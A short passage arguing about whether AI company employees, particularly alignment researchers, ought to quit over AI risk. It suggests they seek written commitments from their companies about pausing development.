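Among employees, the duty not to endanger others is strongest for those who make the models more capable. Alignment researchers add less to the danger, and Plan C would need them most, so Alexander is right to object to a rule that tells them all to leave. Decker adds that if campaigners treat everyone at an AI company as indecent, the companies will stop believing anything the campaigners say about risk. But researchers who stay because they expect their company to give up its lead by pausing are relying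 on a promise that most companies haven't made. They could ask for that promise in writing, including how long the pause would last and what would trigger it, while they can still threaten to leave.
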